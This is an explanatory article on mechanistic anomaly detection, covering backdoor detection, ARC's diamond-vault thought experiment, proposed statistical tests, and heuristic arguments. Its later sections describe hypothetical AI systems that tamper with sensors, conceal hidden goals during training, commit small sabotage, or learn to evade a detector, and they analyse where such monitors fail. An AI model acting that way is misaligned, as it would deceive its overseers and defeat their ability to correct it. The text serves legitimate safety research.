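# Mechanistic anomaly detection: from unusual inputs to unusual reasons for an output

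## Anomaly detection and the problem of the vault cameras

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed way of overseeing machine-learning models. A MAD system flags an output when the model produced it by a different internal process from the one behind its normal outputs, even if the output looks fine or is correct. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that can reach the label "airplane" in two ways. It may respond to the features of an airplane, or to a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to treat as an airplane. Checking the label against the picture does not reveal which one the classifier responded to.

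The proposal comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and its tools come from anomaly detection, a much older branch of statistics.

### How a detector scores a case

Mark Xu, a researcher at the alignment theory nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), used the example of a widget factory to explain ordinary anomaly detection to the podcast host Daniel Filan in July 2023. The factory's owner doesn't know what a bad widget looks like, but does know that the average widget is good. So the owner measures every widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to list the possible defects in advance.

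A software detector works the same way. It fits a statistical model to normal data. The model may be just an average and a spread. The detector gives each new case an anomaly score, a number that grows as the case departs from normal. For example, a widget three standard deviations heavier than average might score 3. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it. A low threshold catches more bad widgets but also produces more false positives, such as a sound widget that happens to be heavy.

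The best threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, so researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. If a detector ranks the bad widget above the good one in nine random pairs out of ten, its AUROC is 0.9; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, preferred it to plain accuracy because a detector that never flags anything is highly accurate whenever anomalies are rare. They also warned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches every anomaly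 but wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. Its AUROC is at least 0.99, yet it raises about a hundred false alarms for each real anomaly.

Safety researchers of the late 2010s wanted such detectors because neural networks tend to fail without any outward sign. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for the field, describes a speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings and makes confident mistakes on noisy ones, and a cleaning robot that brings harsh factory-floor chemicals into an office. The random noise, the noisy recordings and the office are all out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning they differ in kind from the model's training data. A detector that flagged such inputs could prompt the system to ask a person or act cautiously.

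*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their detector used only the probability that the classifier gave to its top answer. That probability is a poor guide to confidence when taken literally, but it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Using it, the detector distinguished photographs of everyday objects from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95.

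Other detectors use the model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, such as the value of one unit in the last hidden layer when the input is a photograph of a stop sign. A detector can treat these numbers as the factory owner treats weight and width. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that this measures whether an input provokes an unusual internal response, not whether it came from an unusual source. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped so heavily with those for cats that a standard detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. The detector failed at finding unusual inputs, but if the goal is to tell whether the model is doing something unusual, not flagging the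 dogs is closer to correct, since the classifier seems to handle a dog much as it handles a cat.

Well before anyone spoke of MAD, backdoors had given researchers a case where the internal response was what mattered. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. For example, a road-sign classifier might read stop signs correctly unless they have a sticker on them, in which case it reads them as speed limits. An attacker can plant this backdoor by adding stickered stop signs, labelled as speed limits, to the training data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) observed that the network gives the stickered stop sign and the genuine speed limit the same label for different reasons. It detects the features of a speed limit in the genuine sign, but the features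 of a stop sign together with the sticker in the other. They expected this "difference in mechanism" to show in the activations, and found that the images the network labelled as speed limits formed two separate clusters in the last hidden layer.

Chen and colleagues did not need any data known to be clean, but MAD usually starts from a trusted set of examples on which the researcher assumes the model behaves normally and for the normal reasons. Like the average widget, this set defines what counts as normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, worked with language models that answer properly in some contexts and by a faulty rule in others. Their trusted set held only easy questions from the contexts that call for proper answers, and they scored the models on harder questions from both kinds of context. They also distinguish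 MAD from backdoor detection, which typically assumes that a rare codeword or pattern in the input triggers the bad behaviour. MAD avoids assumptions about where the odd behaviour comes from.

### The diamond on camera

Mechanistic anomaly detection is motivated by a story in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) about protecting a diamond. The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can stop even sophisticated robbers. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, and so builds an AI system to do it. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure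 picks actions whose predicted video people should like.

Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. The diamond may appear safe at the end because it is safe, or because someone tampered with the camera or put a fake on the pedestal. If the tampering is good enough, the videos look alike, and the search selects action sequences by how their videos look.

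The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the sensors at once. They also consider an arrangement unstable if people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The predictor's computation is another source of information. To predict correctly what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must in some form represent the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where humans cannot check. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, limits the goal to "straightforward" questions that have an unambiguous answer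 known to the model. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is such a question. It concerns a physical object, and answering it requires no theory of what the AI wants or whether it is lying.

The obvious solution is to train on human labels. Developers give the predictor a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. People cannot label the hard cases, so they label easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any attempt at tampering is obvious. Developers hope that a reporter that learns to answer the easy questions honestly will answer the hard ones honestly too.

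Training a reporter on human labels may not make it truthful, because two different kinds of reporter fit the same labels. The direct translator translates what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and converts it to "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor represents and uses the predicted video and the action sequence to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. In easy scenarios people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and the training data doesn't favor either one. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe, but no one can supply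 the label that would distinguish them.

Adding more easy examples does not help. Labelling errors make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces people's mistakes and so matches the labels better than an honest reporter would. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and they count that as a failure because they want a method that works in the worst case.

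### Odd inputs and odd processes

MAD is an attempt to establish the same fact without relying on a reporter's answers. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano describes the approach he and Xu worked out. The trusted set consists of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, so across the set the model predicts a diamond for one normal reason, which is that the diamond stays where it is. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, the detector tests whether the same reason still accounts for the prediction. This requires no labelled examples of tampering, no idea of how a robber might do it, and no full understanding of the model's reasoning. According to Keenan and colleagues, MAD only has to detect that an unusual mechanism is active, and researchers can then use their own tools to examine the case.

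Christiano distinguishes inputs that are themselves outliers from inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. Either can occur without the other, so detecting unusual inputs is not a substitute for mechanistic anomaly detection.

| | Normal internal process | Different internal process |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | A quiet night at the vault; the model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond stays put. Neither detector should flag it. | A night whose input data look routine; the model predicts a diamond on camera because someone will swap in a fake. Only a mechanism detector can be expected to flag it. |
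| Odd input | A sum with larger numbers than any in training, which the model adds by its usual method. An input detector flags it; a mechanism detector should not. | A stop sign with a conspicuous sticker that sets off a backdoor. Both should flag it. |

The dangerous combination is an ordinary input with an unusual process behind it, and it can occur outside the vault example. One of ARC's examples is a language model that writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may write the wrong answer because it does not have the right one, or because it represents the character as ignorant or as a liar. The stories can be of the same sort in each case. Backdoors can be just as inconspicuous. Keenan and colleagues mention triggers such as imperceptible changes to an image, or a text's subject matter rather than a particular phrase. Lowering an input detector's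 threshold does little to help, because if the input scores in the middle of the normal range, a threshold low enough to catch it will also flag a large share of normal inputs.

In the opposite case, the model handles an odd input normally, and flagging it wastes the overseer's attention. Xu's example, from the interview with Filan, is a sum with unusually large numbers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes a related argument about correctness, that a good input monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model would have classified correctly and passes familiar-looking ones that the model gets wrong. Whether the model's process is normal is a separate question from whether its output is correct, so a mechanism detector could correctly pass a dog that the classifier calls a cat, because the classifier reached the wrong label by its usual process.

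The distinction between the table's two columns is only as firm as the definition of "the same process". Filan raised the case of an AI journalist that meets a coup unlike any event in its training. Xu answered that the detector should stay quiet if the journalist still describes what its cameras show, and should flag the journalist if it starts making things up. Filan remained sceptical because a person who learns a new board game reasons as before only at a very high level of description. At that level, an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over also does nothing new on the day it takes over.

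Christiano and Xu made their proposal in November 2022. It grew out of the previous year's ELK report, whose top candidate solution was to examine the "reasons" for consistency in a model's predictions. ARC had turned almost entirely to that approach in the months between. Christiano called his account informal and acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of what an "explanation" of a model's behaviour is.

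## The case for judging the reasons behind an output

Christiano argued in 2022 that if someone could explain a model's normal predictions, a detector could catch tampering that no person can see. The proposal still needs a formal definition of "explanation", but its main strengths and weaknesses are clear even with the everyday meaning of the word.

### The problem in general form

ARC starts with a function f that runs the AI model on an input and returns a number for one property of the output. In the vault, f(x) could be 1 if the model predicts a diamond on camera in situation x, and 0 if it doesn't. On the training set D, here the trusted set, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation across D, and how much comes from new ones.

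Suppose the owner takes the diamond out of the vault half the time, so it appears on camera in half of the trusted situations and E[f] is 0.5. If the model predicts a diamond for x*, then f(x*) is 1 and the difference to explain is also 0.5. The ordinary reasons account for all of this difference if the diamond is in its place and reflects light into the camera, but for none of it if someone has taped a photograph of a diamond over the lens. A detector that uses only f(x*) can't distinguish the two cases, because f(x*) is 1 in both.

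A useful explanation of the model's prediction must distinguish a diamond that is still there from a tampered camera. One true explanation is that training rewarded the model for matching reality, and in reality diamonds stay where they are. But training also rewards correctly predicting what a tampered camera will show, so this explanation fits both cases equally well. ARC calls it teleological and instead seeks a mechanistic explanation, which describes how these particular weights, run on these inputs, produce this pattern of predictions. The pattern needs explaining because it is so specific. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from different cameras are consistent, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. A mechanistic explanation might be that the model represents a stable arrangement of atoms, which reflects light in the same way at each moment.

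Christiano applies this explanation to a theft in which a robber takes the diamond between two frames of video and leaves a fake. The picture stays the same, but now only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even a copy that matched every atom would not restore the normal reason. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to dislodge them, whereas here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the arrangement as it was. Christiano suspects that no theft can leave a diamond appearing on camera for the normal reason. If some action did, he finds it plausible to define that action as not stealing the diamond.

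MAD doesn't require a person to understand the model, unlike mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's components compute in terms that people can follow. Suppose one component of a simple predictor estimates whether the diamond is safe, gone, or gone behind a screen painted to look like the vault, and another turns that estimate into a picture. A researcher studies the predictor only on situations without tampering and maps everything that affects the output there. The map leaves out the machinery for painted screens because it never affects the output in those situations. When a robber does put up a screen, the mapped components no longer account for the picture, and the researcher can detect that something is missing without knowing what it is.

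The researcher could also do this without knowing what the mapped components mean, as long as they know which ones normally produce the output and how. A program could therefore draw the map and compare new cases against it even if people couldn't read the map, which should make the task easier than full interpretability.

### A test that assumes the worst

A real model is unlikely to have a single reason for predicting a diamond. It may have a thousand rules of thumb for when images stay the same. Tampering can also be among the reasons that explain the model's behaviour on the trusted set, because the model may assign tampering a small probability even if nobody tampered in those examples. Developers would then have an explanation with many reasons and not know which are bad. ARC proposes a test that requires only a limit on how common the bad reasons are.

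1. Explain why the model so often predicts a safe-looking diamond on the trusted set. In the simplest case the explanation is a list of N separate reasons, which never overlap and which occur with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons.
3. Call a subset of the reasons plausibly good if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, meaning that its probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).
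4. When a new case comes in, work out what fraction of the prediction each plausibly good subset explains, and take the lowest fraction as the score. If some plausibly good subset fails to explain the prediction, flag the case.

Here, a low score is suspicious. The complete set of good reasons is itself plausibly good, because leaving out all the bad ones removes a share smaller than ε. Nobody knows which subset it is, so the detector uses the lowest score over all the candidates, which can't be higher than this subset's score. If tampering alone produced the prediction, the good reasons explain none of it, so the lowest score is zero and the detector flags the case. As long as the explanation is correct and ε is large enough, the detector catches tampering, but it also raises false alarms.

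When a single reason lies behind the new case, the detector flags the case if that reason accounts for no more than ε of the trusted behaviour, because the other reasons then still explain at least 1 − ε of it.

The table covers two trusted sets with ε = 0.001, so a plausibly good subset must explain at least 0.999 of the behaviour. In both sets, the diamond appears safe for one of three reasons, and tampering has a probability of 0.0001. The sets differ in how often somebody tries to steal the diamond and fails.

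| Reason left out | Frequent thefts: share still explained | Rare thefts: share still explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody disturbs the diamond (0.9000 or 0.9994) | 0.1000, too little to leave out | 0.0006, too little to leave out |
| The vault stops a theft (0.0999 or 0.0005) | 0.9001, too little to leave out | 0.9995, enough, so the detector flags stopped thefts |
| Someone tampers with the camera (0.0001 in both) | 0.9999, enough, so the detector flags tampering | 0.9999, enough, so the detector flags tampering |

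When thefts are frequent, the test correctly flags only tampering. When they are rare, it also flags a vault that has just protected the diamond. Developers could fix this example by lowering ε to 0.0002. A plausibly good subset would then have to explain 0.9998, and the 0.9995 that remains without the stopped thefts would fall short. But developers would have to know that tampering was rarer than 0.0002. If the trusted set contained no attempted thefts, stopped thefts could be at least as rare in the explanation as tampering, and no choice of ε would separate them.

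Ordinary situations can also cause false alarms. Christiano imagines that ε is one in a billion and that the model's behaviour rests on a billion equally common kinds of object permanence. Each kind is then rare enough to leave out of the explanation, so the detector can't tell it from tampering. He considers this problem mild and manageable. Developers could make ε smaller, or have the AI choose its plans so that the reasons come up about as often as they normally do.

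The test also depends heavily on what counts as a reason. Christiano wants choosing a subset of the explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum. If the explanation could be divided in any way, the detector could use a subset that covers every case except the new one. That subset would explain practically all of the trusted behaviour and none of the new case, so the detector would flag everything.

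In the comments on ARC's post, Charlie Steiner asked whether the scheme only moves the problem elsewhere, since an AI that judges whether a model is reasoning normally would presumably need checking too. Christiano answered that the scheme uses two searches rather than a second AI as judge. The first looks for an explanation of the training behaviour, and the second looks for a part of that explanation that covers nearly all of the behaviour but not the new case. He described both as problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find. Developers could then give the searches to a system they don't trust and verify the results, but only if "explanation" is defined in a way that makes verification quick.

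### Good plans for new reasons

Christiano considers the weakness shown in the table's rare-thefts column the more severe one. Suppose that nobody tries to rob the vault during training, but the AI has worked out how to stop a robber. When a robber does come, the AI's defence is a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, so the detector flags it just as it would flag tampering.

Vaniver, commenting on ARC's post, argued that this is the typical important case, not an exception, because people want advanced AI to do things that nobody has managed to do. If an AI designs a drug for a cancer that has no cure, the drug can't work for the normal reason, because there are no earlier successes to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason but need not remain healthy for the normal reason. Vaniver had partly anticipated this reply,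 granting that there may be a normal reason for a patient to be healthy but doubting that the same approach would work for something like the design of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to collect its energy.

Xu met the same difficulty in his interview with Filan (2023). Filan imagined an AI that has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil appears and says it must now win a game of chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building a wall. Similarly, robbers might send a swarm of nanobots, which the vault shoots down with its own swarm so that the diamond falls back into place. It is hard to see how to draw a boundary that counts this as normal but a doctored camera as anomalous. It also isn't clear how strange an event must be to cause trouble. A detector that distinguishes reasons finely enough might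 raise an alarm because the robber brought a new make of drill.

The most modest response is to accept the alarms and review them. Xu described a routine in which developers list every mechanism that was active in training and flag any case that uses another one. People then inspect the flagged cases and add the harmless mechanisms to the list. He thought this could be enough if the world changes slowly and the AI doesn't need to take actions that people don't understand. If developers have a million trusted cases and new cases come from the same source, he expected about one false alarm per million new cases, and fewer with more data.

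That estimate is too optimistic if there are very many mechanisms. With Christiano's billion equally common kinds of object permanence, a million cases could cover at most a thousandth of them, so nearly every new case would look unprecedented. Xu's routine therefore works only if mechanisms are general enough to recur, just as one method of addition works for numbers of any size.

Review also requires a reviewer who can tell good from bad and has time to do it. Xu gives the example of a meteor heading for Earth, which leaves no time for review. People would want the AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion. In the vault, the reviewer may be unable to tell good from bad, because the concern is tampering good enough to fool any human who looks. ARC concedes that a solution to ELK has to work beyond the trusted set, though for other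 uses it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations and supervise them closely. Christiano adds that a restricted AI could still be very capable, and might carry out plans that no human could understand, provided that the last stretch, from the diamond to the camera, worked as it always had.

### Two sensors and what they share

A more ambitious reply relies on that last stretch. Xu told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but could be in the vault for any reason. A detector would then judge only the link between the diamond and the camera and ignore how the diamond stayed put, whether through a wall or a game of chess.

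Xu first suggested dividing the AI into parts. One part proposes an action, another predicts its consequences, and an image classifier checks the predicted footage for a diamond. The detector could leave out the part that proposes actions. Filan objected that someone would have to find these parts inside a trained network or build the network that way, and Xu said he didn't find this particular hope very plausible either. With a single sensor, there is also no obvious place to divide the process, because the devil's chess game, the safe diamond and the light entering the lens all lie on one causal path to the same picture.

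A second sensor helps to locate "the diamond is safe" among the causes of the camera's reading. In ARC's version, the diamond sits on a pressure plate that registers if anything disturbs it. The camera and the plate work differently, but their readings normally share a cause, which is that the diamond is safe. ARC proposes to identify this shared cause as the nearest point where the causal histories of the two readings meet.

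Xu explained to Filan how a detector could use this without knowing what a diamond is. If the diamond is in place half the time, each of two sensors reads "diamond" half the time. If the readings were unrelated, both sensors would read "diamond" a quarter of the time, but they both do so half the time because the diamond causes both readings. Separate faults might also make both sensors read "diamond" at once, but perhaps only once in a thousand cases. An explanation that assumes such double faults never happen leaves only about a thousandth of the behaviour in training unexplained.

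The modified test still requires a subset of reasons to explain at least 1 − ε of the joint readings on the trusted set. The subset must now also explain each reading separately in the new case. Among the subsets that pass, the detector looks for the one that least explains why both sensors read "diamond" together.

If the AI has built a wall against a robber, the subset has to include the wall, because nothing else explains what the camera shows. It also has to include the link from a safe diamond to both sensors, because that link accounts for nearly all of the trusted cases. The wall keeps the diamond safe and a safe diamond sets off both sensors, so the subset explains the joint reading even if no one has built a wall before. If the AI has instead tampered with the camera and the plate, the subset must include both acts of tampering to explain the individual readings, but it can leave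 out their joint effect, which hardly mattered in training. The subset then doesn't explain the joint reading, so the detector flags the case.

Xu's example has five levers, each costing a dollar to flip. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on one sensor and the fifth the other. An AI that looks for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will flip the last two, which costs a dollar less than building the wall. The modified test rejects that plan and accepts the wall. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns more generally that where tampering is easier than success, developers may build powerful systems that corrupt their measurements, and that repeated improvements to the measurements may only postpone the failure until it is catastrophic.

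Filan was not convinced that tampering would always break into separate pieces. If a capable AI wants both sensors to show a diamond, and what it wants tends to happen, then its wish is a common cause of both readings. Xu answered that an explanation needs more detail than that, because a wish doesn't guarantee that a particular action will work, and the account of why it worked still has to go through each sensor in turn. He also said he found this area confusing. Filan then asked about an AI that improves the measurements by keeping the people who watch the cameras healthy and alert, since this too could change how their judgments correlate. As a fallback, Xu suggested that people make all such upgrades themselves. A detector built around five cameras would ignore a sixth until someone supplied a new trusted set that included it.

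ARC put the two-sensor test aside until it knew more about how explanations would work. Christiano said in a reply to Vaniver that he was more confident in the choice of research problem than in this strategy.

### Tampering that falls apart halfway

A later idea at ARC uses the same two sensors but considers what happens when part of a plan is removed. Deleting half the steps of an honest plan to defend the diamond may leave the door unlocked and let the robber take the diamond, but the cameras would still agree that it is gone. Deleting half the steps of a plan to doctor both cameras leaves one showing a diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. If the predictor can predict what the cameras would show for incomplete versions of a plan, a contradiction between them is evidence of tampering. Novelty doesn't matter here, since a half-finished game of chess with the devil should not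 make the cameras disagree.

The idea has serious gaps. A plan with 30 steps has more than a billion incomplete versions, too many to try them all, although a clever search might find the revealing ones. An AI could also easily defeat the test by delegating. If its only step is to hire a gang that will doctor every camera, deleting that step means no gang arrives and the cameras agree. A more sophisticated version would delete parts of the explanation of why the plan works instead of parts of the plan. "The gang doctors the left camera" would be a separate piece that the detector could remove. But an honest plan also works for reasons such as the constancy of gravity, and nobody knows what the cameras should show once that reason is removed.

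Honest plans can fail the test too. Suppose the robber, not the AI, wants to tamper with the cameras, and the AI protects the diamond and both cameras. If half of the AI's defences are removed, the robber can reach one camera but not the other. The cameras then disagree, and the detector wrongly attributes the robber's tampering to the AI.

It is also unclear whether this is still MAD. When a plan consists of readable steps, anyone can delete some of them and look at the result without a theory of normal reasons. That makes the experiment promising in its own right, but it doesn't strengthen the original argument, which relied on comparison with trusted cases.

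### The model that has always been waiting

Christiano also hoped to use MAD against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to serve its own aims, then turns on its users once it expects to succeed. His example in ARC's post is a network that predicts videos but wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment it makes false predictions when it sees that they could help a robot rebellion.

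A natural objection is that such a model never changes its reasons, since it predicted well and now lies for the sake of paperclips. Filan gave Xu a version of this in which an AI plans every morning to play nice until day 50 and then take over the world. On day 3, it checks the date and plays nice. On day 50, it makes the same plan and checks the date in the same way.

Christiano's answer depends on what makes the outputs vary. Across the training set, the paperclip model's predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with what it wants people to believe. The same parts of the network may be active in both cases, but the variation has a different source. Xu gave Filan a similar answer. If training ends on day 40, a full explanation of the AI's good behaviour must include the fact that the check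 "is it before day 50?" always returned true. On day 50 it returns false, so the explanation no longer applies, and the detector can raise an alarm without predicting what the AI will do.

In the comments on ARC's post, Vikrant Varma pressed the objection that deceptive reasoning might itself produce the variation in training, for instance in a model that has read about anomaly detection, and would then belong to the normal explanation. Christiano replied by applying the test to a model that keeps asking itself whether to tell the truth or betray its users, and that always decides to tell the truth during training. Replacing that decision with the constant "tell the truth" leaves the model's behaviour on the training set unchanged. An explanation that uses the constant is therefore plausibly good, but it can't account for the model's first lie. Although an explanation that covers both honesty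 and betrayal may well exist, the model would still be flagged, because the detector needs only one adequate explanation of the training behaviour that fails in the new case.

This answers the simple form of the objection well, but it makes the false alarms worse. Xu pointed out that a model trained entirely before 2024 has another check that always gives the same result, and that this result will change on New Year's Day for a harmless reason. A detector that flags every such change will flag many harmless ones. If developers loosen it so that the AI can respond to new situations in new ways, an attempted takeover may pass as another new plan for pursuing the same aims. The two-sensor test helps little here, because a model that seizes power without faking a measurement leaves no suspicious pair of readings. Neither Christiano's argument nor Xu's establishes that there is a line separating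 betrayal from harmless novelty, though one may exist.

The answer also assumes that the decision to be honest was constant. A deceptive model might commit small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training. If the reasons behind them account for more than ε of the trusted behaviour, the test can't leave them out, and later sabotage of the same kind passes as normal. Xu told Filan that he did not quite know how developers could be sure of their trusted set. He raised the possibility of starting from a randomly initialised network, which is too incoherent to hack any sensors, and checking whether the diamond appears for the same reason under the trained network.

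After an alarm, ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the case that triggered it. Christiano notes that this may not be enough when the shutdown would itself cause a catastrophe, or when people can't judge the flagged case well enough to provide a training signal. Retraining could also teach a model to evade the detector rather than stop it from attempting betrayal. This risk is smaller if alarms are rare, a slow but reliable review supplies the right answer each time, and the model learns from a handful of examples.

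### Whether the argument could turn out to be wrong

Ramana Kumar, another commenter on ARC's post, doubted that a mechanistic explanation would continue to track real diamonds. The circuits it describes might do something that resembles object permanence on the training set without representing objects at all, and they might keep producing the same prediction in the same way after the diamond is gone. In Varma's version of this concern, a very capable robber learns to exploit a model's alien notion of object permanence.

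Christiano was willing to assume that the model's concepts are arbitrarily strange, but he still wanted to know how it could predict the picture correctly when something in the vault, such as a swap or a doctored camera, keeps the picture unchanged. He asked what circuit could handle both the ordinary diamond and the swap, with no part of the explanation applying to only one of them. If the model predicts the picture wrongly, that is an ordinary error that developers can correct with new data. He had found no convincing example of such a circuit and tentatively believed that none exist.

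Kumar then suggested that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone although the normal explanation still applies to its prediction. If "knowing" just means that the normal explanation doesn't apply, no such predictor can exist, and ARC has solved ELK by definition. Christiano disagreed and listed several places where the plan could fail. There may be no suitable notion of explanation, or no way to decide whether one applies to a particular input. There may be so many sub-explanations that the false alarms become unmanageable, or no efficient way to find explanations. He also proposed a way to search for counterexamples that avoids the word "know". One would only need to describe a model that training could produce and that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, where no explanation distinguishes the tampering from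 the normal case. And if ARC ever had a working method, anyone could test on backdoors whether it distinguishes the mechanisms.

That reply makes the proposal testable in principle, but most of the tests need a definition that doesn't exist yet. In 2023, Xu told Filan that they would most likely get nothing, though if the basic ideas were right he expected them to work for unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview that gives one ARC researcher's own views, lists MAD as an optional part of the organisation's plan. He writes that MAD would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and the work has mostly been deprioritised. ARC has often studied an easier problem instead, in which a slow, trusted model supplies the right answer, which determines what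 counts as an anomaly.

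## Theoretical results on telling mechanisms apart

Most ways of checking the proposal need a definition of "explanation", and ARC published a first attempt at one in the same month as the proposal. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the reasoning mathematicians use when they can't prove something. This reasoning produces a "heuristic argument", an explanation that is weaker than a proof and can be revised when someone points out new structure.

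### Independent until shown otherwise

Some pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by two, and we can estimate how many such pairs there are below a large number N. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if the two events are unrelated, the probability is 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. This isn't a proof, because the events might be related, and in fact they are. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also make an estimate useless. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

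Such arguments treat two quantities as independent until there is a reason to think they are correlated. Christiano and colleagues use a small logic circuit to show how ignoring correlations can give a wrong estimate. Two AND gates share an input and feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. If every gate's inputs were independent, each AND gate would output 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit would output 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25, because gates that share an input tend to give the same output. Keeping track of correlations between pairs of gates gives a better estimate.

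The same bookkeeping works in a neural network. Suppose a network receives two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁. A unit in the next layer adds h₁ and h₂, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. The average output can be worked out without running the network on a single input:

1. Both h₁ and h₂ have mean 0. Their variances are 2 and 1.
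2. If they were independent, their sum would have variance 3. The positive part of a normal variable with mean 0 averages about 0.4 times its standard deviation, so the estimate would be 0.69.
3. But x₁ contributes to both, which gives them a covariance of 1. The variance of the sum is therefore 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 5, and the average output is 0.89.

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC calls this method covariance propagation. It repeats the calculation layer by layer, each time treating the layer's values as jointly normal. The answer here is exact, but the second layer's output isn't normal because it is never negative, so errors appear in later layers.

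MAD could use the covariance because it enters as a separate term with an identifiable source. A detector could drop the term and measure how much of the output goes unexplained, as Christiano's ε test does with reasons. General rules for combining such terms are hard to find. Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments and give the same answer regardless of the order of the arguments. They knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted, and their best attempt for circuits often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

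Even an ideal estimator would be vulnerable to selective evidence. Suppose A, B and C can each be +1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct argument has made the estimate worse. Anyone who chooses which correct arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator, which is a problem for a detector that works by searching through arguments.

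In 2022, Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, proposed a rival notion of explanation called causal scrubbing. A researcher writes down a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and for what. The researcher then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. In the small network above, the hypothesis "only x₁ matters" would fail, because swapping in a different x₂ changes the output. Causal scrubbing already works on real networks, which heuristic arguments mostly don't. But it tests a hypothesis on samples, so a mechanism that never operates in those samples can't affect the result. ARC wants explanations that follow from the weights because the mechanism it worries about may not have operated in any sample yet.

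### Two ways to pass a primality test

Even with a good definition of explanation, MAD would face a computational problem, because two different mechanisms might be impossible to tell apart in a reasonable time. Christiano discusses this problem in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, and his best example comes from number theory.

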